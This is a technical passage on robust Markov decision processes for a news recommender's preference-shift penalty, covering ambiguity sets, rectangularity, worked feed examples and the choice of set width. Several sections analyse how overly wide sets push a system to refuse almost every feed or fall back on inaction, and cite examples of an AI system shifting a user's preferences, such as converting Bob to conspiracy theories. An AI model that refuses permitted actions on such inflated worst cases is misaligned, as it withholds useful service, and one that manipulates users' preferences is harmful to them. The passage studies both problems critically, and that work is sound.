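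Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, analyse a second algorithm, policy iteration, for (s,a)-rectangular sets. The algorithm finds the worst model for the current policy, switches each state to the action with the best worst-case value, and repeats until the policy stops changing. For L1 balls and a fixed discount factor, they prove that the number of arithmetic operations grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities have. For L2 balls, deciding whether the worst-case value exceeds a threshold is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, a problem with no known polynomial-time method. This hardness applies only to exact answers, and repeated passes can still approximate the value as closely as designers like.

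The worst case takes longer to compute for sets that are only s-rectangular, because each update requires solving a small game. In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) reduce each update to a few simpler problems. Their algorithms run several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and are often only a logarithmic factor slower than methods for ordinary MDPs.

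### One inner problem by hand

For every state and feed, each pass of the recursion finds the distribution within the allowed radius that gives the worst expected outcome. Suppose a reader's tastes tomorrow can be unchanged, mildly changed or strongly changed, with shifts of 0, 0.3 and 1. The probabilities estimated from the logs are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the expected shift is $0.2\times0.3+0.1\times1=0.16$.

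Under an L1 ball of radius $\psi$, the adversary can move at most $\psi/2$ of probability. In the worst case, it moves probability from the outcome with the smallest shift to the one with the largest, and if the first outcome runs out, it takes from the next smallest. At the radius of 0.37 that came from 100 observations per state and feed, the adversary moves 0.185 from "unchanged" to "strongly changed", and the expected shift becomes $0.2\times0.3+0.285\times1=0.345$.

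| Radius | Unchanged | Mildly changed | Strongly changed | Worst expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 0.037 | 0.6815 | 0.2 | 0.1185 | 0.18 |
| 0.37 | 0.515 | 0.2 | 0.285 | 0.35 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.93 |

As long as the first outcome still has probability left to move, the increase is $\psi/2$ times the gap between the largest and smallest shift, and the middle outcome has no effect on it. Sorting the outcomes is the slowest step, so the calculation is fast even with thousands of states. The full recursion replaces 0, 0.3 and 1 with the worst-case values of the next states, which already include the shifts that might follow.

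To see how the two kinds of rectangularity differ, suppose two feeds both have these estimates. In an (s,a)-rectangular set with a radius of 0.37 for each feed, the adversary sees which feed the app picked before choosing the distribution, so the worst expected shift is 0.345 for either feed and for any mixture of them. Ho and colleagues study s-rectangular sets in which the deviations for all the actions in a state share one budget. With a total budget of 0.37, an app that always uses one feed still faces 0.345, because the adversary spends the whole budget on that feed. If the app flips a coin between the feeds, any probability the adversary moves affects the reader only half the time, and the worst case falls to about 0.25.

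### What rectangularity assumes about a person

A rectangular set lets the adversary make a reader suggestible in one state and stubborn in the next. For example, suppose a reader sees a mixed feed, and each day she switches with probability $g$ between ordinary tastes and a preference for sensational news. The designers know only that $g$ lies between 0.1 and 0.4.

If $g$ is a fixed trait, the chance that she prefers sensational news after a month is about 50 percent for every value in that range, because a more suggestible reader both converts and recovers faster. In a rectangular set, the adversary sets $g$ to 0.4 while she has ordinary tastes and to 0.1 once she has converted, which raises the chance to $0.4/(0.4+0.1)$, or 80 percent. If she would have kept her ordinary tastes under the reference policy, the penalty is 60 percent too large for any person with a stable temperament.

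The rectangular figure of 80 percent would be correct for someone whose suggestibility changes daily in the worst possible way, since an adversary who could pick a new $g$ each day after seeing her current tastes would also reach it. If $g$ varied from day to day for reasons unrelated to her tastes, such as tiredness, her chance of preferring sensational news would never exceed 50 percent. The excess over 50 percent comes entirely from letting $g$ depend on her tastes. Such a dependence is possible, since people may find it easier to acquire a habit than to lose it, and a designer with evidence of that kind would have a reason to accept the larger penalty.

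If the set is rectangular, letting the model change over time does not make the worst case any worse. Asadi and colleagues note that, with discounted costs, an adversary who always makes the same choice for a given state and action is as strong as one who reacts to the whole history.

Kumar and colleagues argue geometrically that rectangular sets are too cautious. If each state has one uncertain number, a rectangular set is a box, and a limit on the total deviation gives a ball inside it. At the corners of the box, every state deviates as far as possible at once, which is very unlikely. In ten dimensions, the ball fills only about a quarter of one percent of the box. But the penalty depends only on the worst model in the set, so the volumes exaggerate the effect. If errors in all ten states raise the shift equally, the worst corner of the box raises it about 3.2 times as much as the worst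 point in the ball.

### Sets that tie states together

Designers can keep the modeled person consistent by using a set in which the choice for one state limits the choices for others. Sets built from psychological theories already do this. Under mere exposure, for example, a single rate governs a reader's response in every state. These sets have so few parameters that designers don't need the recursion. Five rules with 20 parameter values each give 100 models, few enough to simulate one by one, although the worst parameter value could lie between two of the tested values.

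With many parameters, the adversary's problem can be intractable. Grand-Clément presents a proof that computing the worst case is NP-hard for general convex sets, even when there is only one possible policy. The proof uses a map of $n$ towns connected by one-way roads. A traveller starts in the first town and earns a reward of 1 on every visit to it. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of the roads out of each town must sum to one, and so must those of the roads into it. Because of the rule on roads in, the adversary can't choose the probabilities for each town independently.

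To minimise the return, the adversary must keep the traveller away from the first town as long as possible, and the longest possible average absence is $n$ steps. The worst-case return equals $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ exactly when the map has a round trip that visits every town once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard, so finding the worst case is at least as hard.

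Petrik and colleagues proved that the coupled comparison with a reference policy is NP-hard to compute, even over rectangular sets. For ordinary returns, Grand-Clément shows that rectangularity is close to necessary, because a convex set must be s-rectangular if the recursion gives the right answer for every reward, starting point and discount factor.

Researchers have proposed several kinds of set between the rectangular and the general:

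- **r-rectangular sets.** The transition probabilities for every state and action are a known mixture of a few shared distributions, called factors, and the adversary chooses each factor separately. For a news reader, one factor could describe where her tastes go after sensational items and another where they go after ordinary ones. The adversary then has to use the same response to sensational items in every state. Goyal and Grand-Clément studied models of this kind in 2023. Designers have to know the mixture weights in advance.
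- **A limit on the number of deviations.** The model may depart from the best estimate in only a few states, an idea that goes by the name "lightning does not strike twice". In the example of the mixed feed, take $g=0.25$ as the best estimate and let only one of the two states depart from it. The adversary's best move is to make recovery slower, and the chance of preferring sensational news is $0.25/(0.25+0.1)$, or about 71 percent instead of 80.
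- **k-rectangular sets.** These generalise both rectangular sets and limits on deviations. The number $k$ caps how many different menus of options the adversary's earlier choices can leave for the remaining states. A rectangular set leaves one menu whatever the adversary has done. The limit of one deviation leaves two, depending on whether the adversary has already used it.

Kumar and colleagues cite a result that r- and k-rectangular sets are either equivalent to s-rectangular ones or intractable. Grand-Clément is more hopeful, reporting that several non-rectangular sets keep good properties when the reward for a step does not depend on the next state. A preference-shift penalty can satisfy this condition if designers assign the penalty for each day's shift to the reader's state that day.

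Kumar and colleagues study balls that limit the total deviation across all states and actions. The standard hardness proof needs many separate constraints, so it doesn't apply to a ball, which has only one. They split the ball into (s,a)-rectangular pieces, each of which divides the total radius differently among the states and actions, and search over the divisions. They call these balls potentially tractable, which is weaker than proving that an efficient algorithm exists. They also assume a radius small enough that no probability turns negative. If some change of taste never appears in the logs, its estimated probability is zero and every positive radius violates that assumption.

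Tying states together can also make the best policy depend on where readers start. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a safe action is best for people known to start in one state. If half of them start in another state, the best choice in the first state is a coin flip between the safe action and a risky one. The model that makes the risky action fail in the first state gives the highest reward in the second, so the two risks partly cancel. An app that uses such a set of models might need different policies for two countries whose readers differ only in their initial tastes.

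### Adding the reference course

The robust Bellman equation covers returns, which are sums of rewards that depend on the current state. A preference-shift penalty compares two courses, so the reader's current tastes are not enough to compute it. No published work that the searches for this topic found covers this case, but the usual trick in dynamic programming is to add the missing information to the state. Let $u$ be the reader's present tastes and $w$ the tastes she would have had under the reference policy. If $d(u,w)$ is the penalty for one day's difference between them, the worst-case shift of a fixed policy satisfies

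$$V(u,w)=d(u,w)+\gamma\max_{m\in\mathcal U}\sum_{u',w'}P_m(u',w'\mid u,w)\,V(u',w').$$

Here $P_m$ advances the reader and her reference copy together. The app's policy chooses the reader's feed and the reference policy chooses the copy's, but the reader and copy both respond according to the same model $m$. When the two have the same tastes and see the same feed, the simulation should also give them the same random draw. The reference policy then has a shift of zero, because the reader's tastes always match her copy's.

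This recursion keeps the comparison coupled within each day but not from one day to the next, since the adversary can use different models for different pairs $(u,w)$. The adversary can still use any single model throughout, so the result is an upper bound on the true coupled worst case, which is NP-hard to compute exactly. The recursion squares the number of states, so 10 preference states make 100 pairs and 100 make 10,000. If designers measure the shift from each reader's initial tastes, $w$ never changes and the calculation takes less computation.

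The recursion above evaluates a policy. To optimise one, designers could use the total score, engagement minus the weighted shift, as the reward, but the worst case would then apply to engagement too, with the drawbacks described earlier. If the worst case applies only to the shift, designers can still evaluate a policy with two recursions, one for engagement under the nominal model and one for the shift. But choosing the best feed state by state no longer guarantees an improvement, because the two recursions weight future states differently, so a change that helps in every state considered alone can lower the overall score. The step-by-step training described for short lists is then more practical, although the convergence proof doesn't cover an objective that uses two models at once.

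A policy optimised this way may also need $w$ as an input when it chooses a feed. The app would then have to keep estimating what each reader would have liked without it, as Carroll and colleagues' counterfactual network does.

### Learned models

Neural-network models usually represent tastes as continuous vectors, so there is no table of transition probabilities for the adversary to change. Robotics researchers have approximated the adversary instead. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start with a trained controller and a learned model that predicts the robot's next state. At each simulated step, they push the prediction in the direction that most reduces expected future reward, while keeping it within a fixed distance of the original. One to three steps of this search were enough to reach a point where it found nothing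 worse nearby. The controller then picks the action that does best against these pessimistic predictions.

In tests on a simulated arm and a simulated hopping robot, the method lost less performance than the original controller when experimenters changed physical properties such as friction and mass. The method also stops a simulated run when the predictions from an ensemble of models differ too much. Without that rule, the method did worse than the original controller in a test on the arm.

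For a recommender, the adversary would push the reader's predicted preference vector toward a larger shift. The radius would then be a distance between tastes, which is easier to discuss with a psychologist than a distance between probability distributions. But the search can miss the worst model. Herremans and colleagues also have no worst-case value function, so they measure harm by a robot's value function in the unperturbed environment, and they acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee.

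A search that misses the worst model makes the penalty too small, which is more dangerous for readers than the overly large penalty a rectangular set produces. Designers can restart the search from several points and compare the result with a direct simulation of each model on their list. The search has failed if any model within the radius produces a larger shift than the search found.

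## Why a wide set flags almost every action

Designers who worry that the ambiguity set omits the true model will tend to keep adding models, which can raise the penalties but never lower them. Eventually almost every feed has a penalty so large that only the reference policy remains acceptable. By then the penalties are also too similar to distinguish a harmful feed from a harmless one.

### A third model for the three feeds

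Suppose the news app is again choosing between the unranked feed W, the balanced feed B and the sensational feed S, with a penalty weight of 5. A colleague proposes a third model, $m_3$, in which any ranked feed shifts readers toward sensational news, perhaps because they trust whatever an app puts at the top. Under $m_3$, the chance that a reader comes to prefer sensational news is 0.10 for W, 0.45 for B and 0.40 for S.

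| | W | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Worst-case shift, $m_1$ and $m_2$ | 0 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Worst-case score, $m_1$ and $m_2$ | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Worst-case shift with $m_3$ added | 0 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Worst-case score with $m_3$ added | 1.0 | −0.15 | 0.5 |

B falls from first place to last, and the app serves the unranked feed. S's score doesn't change, because its shift is 0.30 under both $m_1$ and $m_3$. The other two models no longer affect the penalties, since $m_3$ alone would give the same ones.

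Designers who find this result too strict might lower the penalty weight $\lambda$. With only $m_1$ and $m_2$ in the set, B wins at any weight between about 1.4 and 30, so even a rough choice of weight gives a sensible answer. With $m_3$ added, B doesn't win at any weight. W, the unranked feed, stays first as the weight falls from 5 to about 3.3, and then S, the most sensational feed, overtakes it.

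### The general argument

Let $D_{\max}$ be the largest shift that any feed could cause. Suppose that for every feed except the reference, the set contains a model under which the shift is at least $D_{\max}-\epsilon$. The worst-case penalty for each of these feeds then lies between $\lambda(D_{\max}-\epsilon)$ and $\lambda D_{\max}$, so any two of these penalties differ by at most $\lambda\epsilon$. If the engagement of two of these feeds differs by more than $\lambda\epsilon$, the more engaging one ranks higher, regardless of how it affects readers.

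As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, the objective becomes engagement minus a constant for every feed except the reference. If the constant is larger than the largest engagement gain any feed has over the reference, the platform chooses the reference. If it is smaller, the platform chooses the most engaging feed, as it would with no penalty. It chooses arbitrarily between feeds with equal engagement.

A set can flag every feed even if no single model in it makes all feeds harmful. Suppose an app has 20 feeds and the set contains 20 models. Under each model, a different feed causes a shift of 0.5 and the other 19 cause none. Every feed then has a worst-case shift of 0.5. Psychological rules with a separate susceptibility for each topic can produce sets like this. If the app picks one of the 20 feeds at random, the worst-case shift falls to 0.025, because only one feed in 20 is harmful under each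 model. Randomizing doesn't help if the set is rectangular, because the adversary can then make all 20 feeds harmful at once.

Widening a confidence region has the same effect as adding models. In the next table, $m_1$ is the best estimate and each feed has its own L1 ball, as in the count-based construction. W scores 1.0 in every row.

| Radius | Worst-case shift, B | Worst-case shift, S | Score, B | Score, S |
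|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.037 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | −2.1 | −3.0 |
| 1.6 | 0.92 | 1.00 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −3.4 | −3.0 |

At a radius of 0.37, the app already chooses W, but the penalties still show that S is worse than B. The gap between their penalties shrinks once S's penalty reaches the ceiling of 1, because B's keeps rising. At 1.6 the two feeds tie, and beyond it S ranks higher. Radii this large are plausible. With 100 preference states and three feeds, the earlier formula gives a radius of 1.25 for 100 observations of each state-feed pair, and 1.6 for about 60.

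### When the reference is unsafe

W's shift is zero only because W is the reference, so the zero doesn't show how W affects readers, and retreating to W may be less cautious than it looks. Designers often know little about W's effects, particularly when W represents life without the system, because a platform has no logs of people who have left it.

Suppose a fourth model, $m_4$, describes readers who find the unranked feed dull and move to a site that carries only sensational stories. Under $m_4$, the chance of coming to prefer sensational news is 0.50 for W, 0.20 for B and 0.45 for S. Adding $m_4$ changes none of the worst-case scores, because B and S both have lower chances than W under it, so W still scores best. But if $m_4$ is true, the cautious choice, W, leaves half of the readers preferring sensational news, whereas B would have left a fifth.

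The designers could make B the reference instead, perhaps because readers already use it. With all four models in the set, B then scores 1.6, S scores 0.6, and W scores −0.5 because its worst-case shift is now 0.30, under $m_4$. So with the wide set, whichever of B and W is the reference wins. With only $m_1$ and $m_2$ in the set, B wins in both cases.

Dropping the reference and penalising the highest chance itself doesn't help either, because S then wins on engagement, as it did in the election campaign example.

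### Inaction under a unanimity test

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024), written in part by three of the four people who proposed the preference-shift penalty, studies a related problem and finds a similar tendency to favor doing nothing. It defines a dynamic-reward MDP, in which the system can change the person's reward function. Besides the state $s$, the model tracks $\theta$, which covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the transition function $\mathcal T(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)$ describes how an action changes both $s$ and $\theta$. The same action can therefore be good under one reward function and bad under another.

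In the main example, a system can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories, which would make him a conspiracy theorist. As he is now, Bob values each step of exposure at −100 and each step without it at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he would value each step of exposure at 100 and each step without it at −100. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it looks three or more steps ahead, because three steps of exposure total 100 and three steps without it total 30.

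Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such cases, two of them their own and both built around an inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. Constrained real-time reward also maximises satisfaction at each moment, but only over policies under which the person's reward function evolves just as it would under inaction. The other, ParetoUD, requires unanimity. With $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the total value of policy $\pi$ as judged by self $\theta$, a policy qualifies only if

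$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

ParetoUD then picks a qualifying policy such that no other qualifying policy would make one self better off without making another worse off. Bob's present self loses 110 with every step of exposure, so only inaction qualifies.

Carroll and colleagues work through five small examples, and in the one about clickbait they treat ordinary news as inaction. Constrained real-time reward selects inaction in all five. ParetoUD selects it in four. In the other, an assistant makes a man more anxious about dehydration so that he drinks more water, an outcome they label hard to assess.

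The unanimity condition is the same as requiring $\min_\theta[EU_\theta(\pi)-EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})]\ge0$. Petrik and colleagues' robust baseline regret has the same form, with transition models in place of selves. Adding selves makes the test harder to pass, just as adding models raises the penalty. The paper notes that a policy must do at least as well as inaction by the standards of each added self. But the paper varies the reward functions and assumes that the dynamics are known, whereas an ambiguity set varies the dynamics, so the result carries over only by analogy. The unanimity test is also stricter than a penalty, because no amount of engagement can make up for a loss to one self. The five toy examples were built to expose failures, so they can't show how often inaction would be the only option in a real system.

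Carroll and colleagues also concede that inaction is hard to define in practice, and call their choice of ordinary news somewhat arbitrary. In another of their examples, a woman called Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an assistant could persuade her of either. If it does nothing, she stays stuck. Her selves disagree about which career is better, but they all rank staying stuck last, so the unanimity test allows the assistant to push her either way.

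### Pessimism about anything new

A theorem about a much more general agent shows why data may fail to narrow a set that is too wide. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines a Bayesian agent with beliefs over a countable collection of world-models. At each step, the agent builds a set by adding models, from most to least probable, until their total probability exceeds $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ gives a wider set. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case return over that set. The agent can also defer to a mentor, such as a human, who then chooses the action.

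Their main safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that the agent could detect with limited computing power. Let $\mu$ be the true world, and let $\mu_E$ be a world that matches $\mu$ until $E$ happens and pays zero reward forever afterwards. The theorem states that, with probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, though the mentor might. Here $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial belief in the true world, and $c_E$ is the ratio of its belief in $\mu_E$ to its belief in $\mu$.

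The proof uses the fact that $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ make the same predictions until $E$ happens. Every observation before then is equally likely under both, so the ratio $c_E$ stays constant. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ stays in the set, and every action that would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers any action with a positive worst-case value. If there is none, it defers to the mentor.

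The theorem doesn't depend on whether $E$ is bad. This is useful for safety because designers need not describe the catastrophes they fear, but it also means the agent treats a harmless novelty like a catastrophe. In the news app, the counterpart of $\mu_E$ is a model in which readers behave as they have so far until the app first serves feed B, after which they all permanently prefer sensational news. Logs collected before then can't rule out this model. If the set contains such a model for every untried feed, the worst-case penalty flags them all.

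The product $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial belief in $\mu_E$. If that belief is one in a million, a 99 percent guarantee requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999999. A set that wide must also include any doomsday model that the agent believes equally, even if its trigger is a harmless novelty such as the app's first recipe page. A long initial period of mentor-led actions can raise the agent's belief in $\mu$, but it doesn't raise $c_E$ while $E$ hasn't happened.

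Cohen and Hutter also prove that, in the long run, their agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's and the chance that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. Deferral falls because the mentor's actions create precedents. The agent can do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of a half, and the agent learns to favour the first. Similarly, an app could let trusted editors choose feeds for some readers and learn from the outcome.

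Cohen and Hutter's guarantees assume that the true world is in the agent's collection, that the rewards it observes never fall to zero, and that it has unlimited computing power. The guarantees also don't cover how long the recovery takes. The assumption that the agent observes its reward fits a news app worst, because the app observes clicks, not tastes. Cohen and Hutter also cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which an agent that always maximised its worst possible return did more harm than good.

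### When refusal is the right answer

Someone could reply that an app shouldn't serve a ranked feed if it can't show that any such feed is safe. Carroll and colleagues similarly suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, designers may need to reconsider whether to build the system at all. Whether the reply succeeds depends on why each feed failed the worst-case test.

With $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ in the set, the case against S is fairly strong. S loses to W under both $m_1$ and $m_3$, so the designers should reject it even if one of those two models is wrong. The case against B depends on $m_3$ alone, so it is only as strong as the evidence for $m_3$. If the designers split their belief between $m_1$ and $m_3$, B has a higher expected score than W as long as they give $m_3$ a probability below about 30 percent. If the only support for $m_3$ is that nobody has disproved it, the designers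 give up 0.6 points of engagement, and possibly a better outcome for readers, by refusing B.

Permanent harm would justify refusing an action at a much lower probability. A designer who saw a 2 percent chance that a feed would do lasting damage to many readers could reasonably reject it, and a penalty weight of 5 is too low to reflect that concern. This argument works only if the reference is safer than the feed, which is false under $m_4$.

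The model can't determine whether refusal is right, so the reason for refusing has to come from outside it. Carroll and colleagues give an example with the same structure and rewards as Bob's, in which an assistant can nudge a tired woman, Diana, to exercise. She dislikes the nudge until she is energised, and then she is glad of it. Under ParetoUD, the assistant must not influence either of them. Most people would probably agree about Bob but hesitate about Diana.

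### Signs that a set is too wide

Designers can check the set before they trust a refusal. The table compares the two sets in the feed example.

| Check | $m_1$ and $m_2$ | With $m_3$ added |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked feeds that lose to the reference | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Gap between the penalties on B and S | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| Model that sets the penalty | $m_1$ for both | $m_3$ for both (tied with $m_1$ for S) |
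| Penalty weights at which B wins | 1.4 to 30 | none |

A feed loses to the reference when its worst-case shift exceeds its extra engagement divided by $\lambda$. That threshold is 0.12 for B and 0.20 for S. If almost every feed loses, the feeds may all be harmful or the set of models may be too wide. To tell which, designers can include feeds that should pass, such as the unranked feed with the weather forecast moved to the top. If those lose too, losing gives no information about any particular feed.

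The penalty decides the order of two feeds only when the gap between their penalties is larger than the gap in their engagement, which is 0.4 for B and S. With two models, the penalty gap is larger. With three, it is smaller, so engagement would decide the order even if B had the lower penalty. Feeds with similar effects will also have similar penalties, so designers should compute the penalty gap under each model separately. If the penalties differ clearly under single models but not under the maximum, the set is the cause.

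One model sets every penalty whenever it predicts larger shifts than all the others. This isn't always a fault, because $m_1$ sets both penalties in the two-model set, and that set ranks the feeds well. But the decision then depends on that model, so designers should find out how well it predicts held-out clicks and whether any experiment supports it. Checking for such a model misses the case of the 20 feeds, where a different model flags each one. Designers can detect that case by counting how many models flag each feed, since the count would be one out of 20 for every feed.

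The result can also be sensitive to choices that should matter little, such as which of two reasonable feeds is the reference. A rectangular set or an uncoupled comparison can produce the same signs, because either can inflate penalties even when the list of models is reasonable. The discussion of how wide to make the set covers ways to narrow it.

### Breaking ties

When several policies have the same worst-case value, which one a solver returns may depend only on how someone wrote down the problem. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with one state that gives no reward and another that gives a reward of 1 per step. From the first state, one action reaches the second with probability $\xi$ and another with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ lies between 0 and 0.5. If $\xi$ is zero, neither action reaches the second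 state, so every policy has a worst-case value of zero. For any other value of $\xi$, the action with probability $2\xi$ is better. At $\xi=0.5$ and a discount factor of 0.9, its value is 6.2, compared with 4.5 for the other action.

One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. For s-rectangular sets, there is provably always a policy that is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case. The algorithm for finding one first computes all the policies that tie for the best worst case, then solves again among them for the best case. If only one policy remains, it is best-effort. If several still tie, a further step compares how quickly their values change as the model moves away from the worst case.

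Abate and colleagues tested the second pass in a grid where an agent sometimes slips. For each direction, the agent had one action with a known chance of slipping and another whose chance was no higher and possibly lower. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, mostly kept whichever action came first in the file. It chose the better action in about 22 percent of states when that action came second, and in 85 to 90 percent when it came first. After the second pass, the figure was 100 percent. The second pass less than doubled the running time, and on the largest grid it added about 11 percent.

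A drawback of solving for the best case with a preference-shift penalty is that it can select the feed with the larger estimated shift. At a radius of 1.6 in the earlier table, B and S tie at −3.0. If the app has to serve one of them, the second pass selects S, because both feeds have the same shift under the most favourable model in the set and S has higher engagement. But the best estimate of the shift is 0.30 for S and 0.02 for B. S is still best-effort, because it beats B under some models and loses under others.

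Designers can break the tie with the nominal model instead, which selects B by 1.5 to 0.5. The winner is still best-effort if it is unique. A policy that dominated it would do at least as well in the worst case, so it would be among the tied policies, and it would do at least as well under the nominal model, so the winner would not be unique. The same argument holds if designers break the tie with any other model in the set, and the set doesn't need to be rectangular.

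Exact ties will be rare when designers estimate shifts by simulation. Abate and colleagues leave for future work the case of policies whose worst case is close to the best but not equal to it. Designers could treat scores within simulation error of each other as tied, though the chosen policy might then have a slightly worse worst case. In the three-model example, the rule never applies because W leads S by half a point and B by more than one.

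## Choosing the width of the set and testing the result

With $m_3$ in the set, the news app serves the unranked feed W, and no penalty weight makes it return to the balanced feed B. Designers who find that too cautious can narrow the set, or keep it and replace the worst case with a less cautious rule. Either way, they give up protection against some of the models, so they need to judge how plausible each one is. Suppose they assign a probability of 0.60 to $m_1$, 0.35 to $m_2$ and 0.05 to $m_3$. The table shows the results of applying six rules to the three feeds, with the penalty weight still at 5.

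| Rule | W | B | S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score over all models | 1.0 | 1.45 | 0.94 | B |
| Worst score, dropping models below 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | B |
| Average over the worst 20 percent | 1.0 | 1.09 | 0.5 | B |
| Average over the worst 10 percent | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.5 | W |
| Worst score, all three models | 1.0 | −0.15 | 0.5 | W |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.0 | W |

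For a set with a radius, the designers have to choose a number before any of these rules apply.

### Reading the radius off a curve

The count-based formula sets the radius by a confidence level, such as 95 percent. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that such a level has no connection to how well the resulting decision performs. They recommend solving the problem at many radii, plotting performance against robustness, and choosing a point on the curve. Their measure of robustness is worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which the worst expected cost of a decision $x$ rises as the set starts to grow:

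$$\mathcal S(x)=\lim_{\varepsilon\downarrow 0}\frac{V(\varepsilon,x)-V(0,x)}{g(\varepsilon)}.$$

Let $V(\varepsilon,x)$ be the worst expected cost over a set of size $\varepsilon$, and let $g(\varepsilon)$ be $\varepsilon$ or $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, depending on the type of set. For small sets, minimising the worst case is almost the same as minimising $V(0,x)+g(\varepsilon)\,\mathcal S(x)$, where $V(0,x)$ is the nominal cost and $\mathcal S(x)$ is the sensitivity. The size of the set therefore determines how much weight sensitivity gets relative to nominal cost.

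Gotoh and colleagues' main example is a shop that orders stock before it knows the demand. If the shop trusts its demand data, it orders 24 units, with an expected profit of 13.2 and a sensitivity of 211. At a set size of 0.114, the profit falls to 10.3 and the sensitivity to 190. At a size of 1.7, the shop orders 44 units, the profit falls to 3.3, and the sensitivity is still 186. The larger set costs another 7.0 of profit and lowers sensitivity by only 4 points, so few shops would want it. When reducing sensitivity costs this much profit, they suggest changing the system. An option to return unsold stock, priced at its expected value, lowered the sensitivity of the 44-unit order to 178 at the same expected profit. A real supplier would probably charge more for it.

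The designers of a news app could draw the same kind of curve. In an invented example, $q$ is the share of sensational items in a feed, engagement is $1+2q-q^2$, and the feed raises the chance that a reader comes to prefer sensational news by $gq$. The best estimate of $g$ is 0.1, and the set includes values up to $0.1+\rho$. With a penalty weight of 5, the best share is $q=1-2.5(0.1+\rho)$.

| $\rho$ | Best share $q$ | Engagement | Worst shift in its own set | Shift if $g=0.4$ | Engagement lost per 0.01 of shift avoided |
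|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.94 | 0.075 | 0.30 | |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 1.86 | 0.094 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.022 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 1.44 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.031 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.044 |

Designers should compare policies by measuring their shifts at the same value of $g$. The worst-case shift within each policy's own set rises and then falls as the set widens, because a wider set allows larger values of $g$ but also makes the policy more cautious. The table therefore measures every policy at $g=0.4$, and its last column shows that each further reduction in shift requires giving up more engagement. A designer who thinks $g$ has a one-in-three chance of being 0.4 and is otherwise 0.1 would stop at $\rho=0.1$, because her expected value of $g$ is 0.2.

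With only three feeds, the curve has few points. If each feed has its own L1 ball around $m_1$, B wins at every radius up to 0.10 and W wins at every larger radius. The designers then only have to decide whether the error could exceed 0.10, rather than choose an exact radius.

Gotoh and colleagues' objection to confidence levels is weaker for an app, because an app can't tune the radius on real outcomes as a shop can. If the choice model is right, a confidence level at least has a definite meaning, which is the chance that the ball contains the true probabilities.

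The type of set matters as well as its size. In the shop example, a set based on a divergence from the data raised the order from 24 to 44. A set that capped how far any outcome's probability could rise lowered it to 18, which increased the shop's largest losses. Gotoh and colleagues conclude that a decision is robust only with respect to a particular set.

For a preference-shift penalty, an L1 ball is a better choice than a Kullback-Leibler ball if designers want to protect the few readers a feed changes most. For the earlier reader, whose tastes might change mildly or strongly overnight, the sensitivity of the expected shift under an L1 ball is 0.5, however rare the strong change is. Under a Kullback-Leibler ball, the sensitivity is proportional to the standard deviation of the shift. It falls from 0.43 to 0.17 if the chance of a strong change drops from 0.1 to 0.001 and the chance of no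 change rises to match.

### A radius for each context

A single radius treats a feed with years of logs like one from last week. Guo's portfolio study, in which a network set the radius each day, shows how to train one that varies. Guo first trained a forecaster, then measured its errors on separate data, and then trained the radius with the pinball loss

$$\ell_\tau(e,\rho)=(\tau-\mathbf 1\{e\le\rho\})(e-\rho),$$

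where $e$ is the forecast error. At $\tau=0.9$, an error larger than the radius costs 0.9 per unit of excess, and an error smaller than the radius costs 0.1 per unit of slack. The cheapest radius is therefore one that exceeds 90 percent of errors. A penalty on large radii and a final round of training on the portfolio's own losses followed, but that final round raised the annual return by less than 0.1 percentage points. Although the fixed radius earned more overall, the varying one earned slightly more during market falls, a comparison that covered only 129 trading days.

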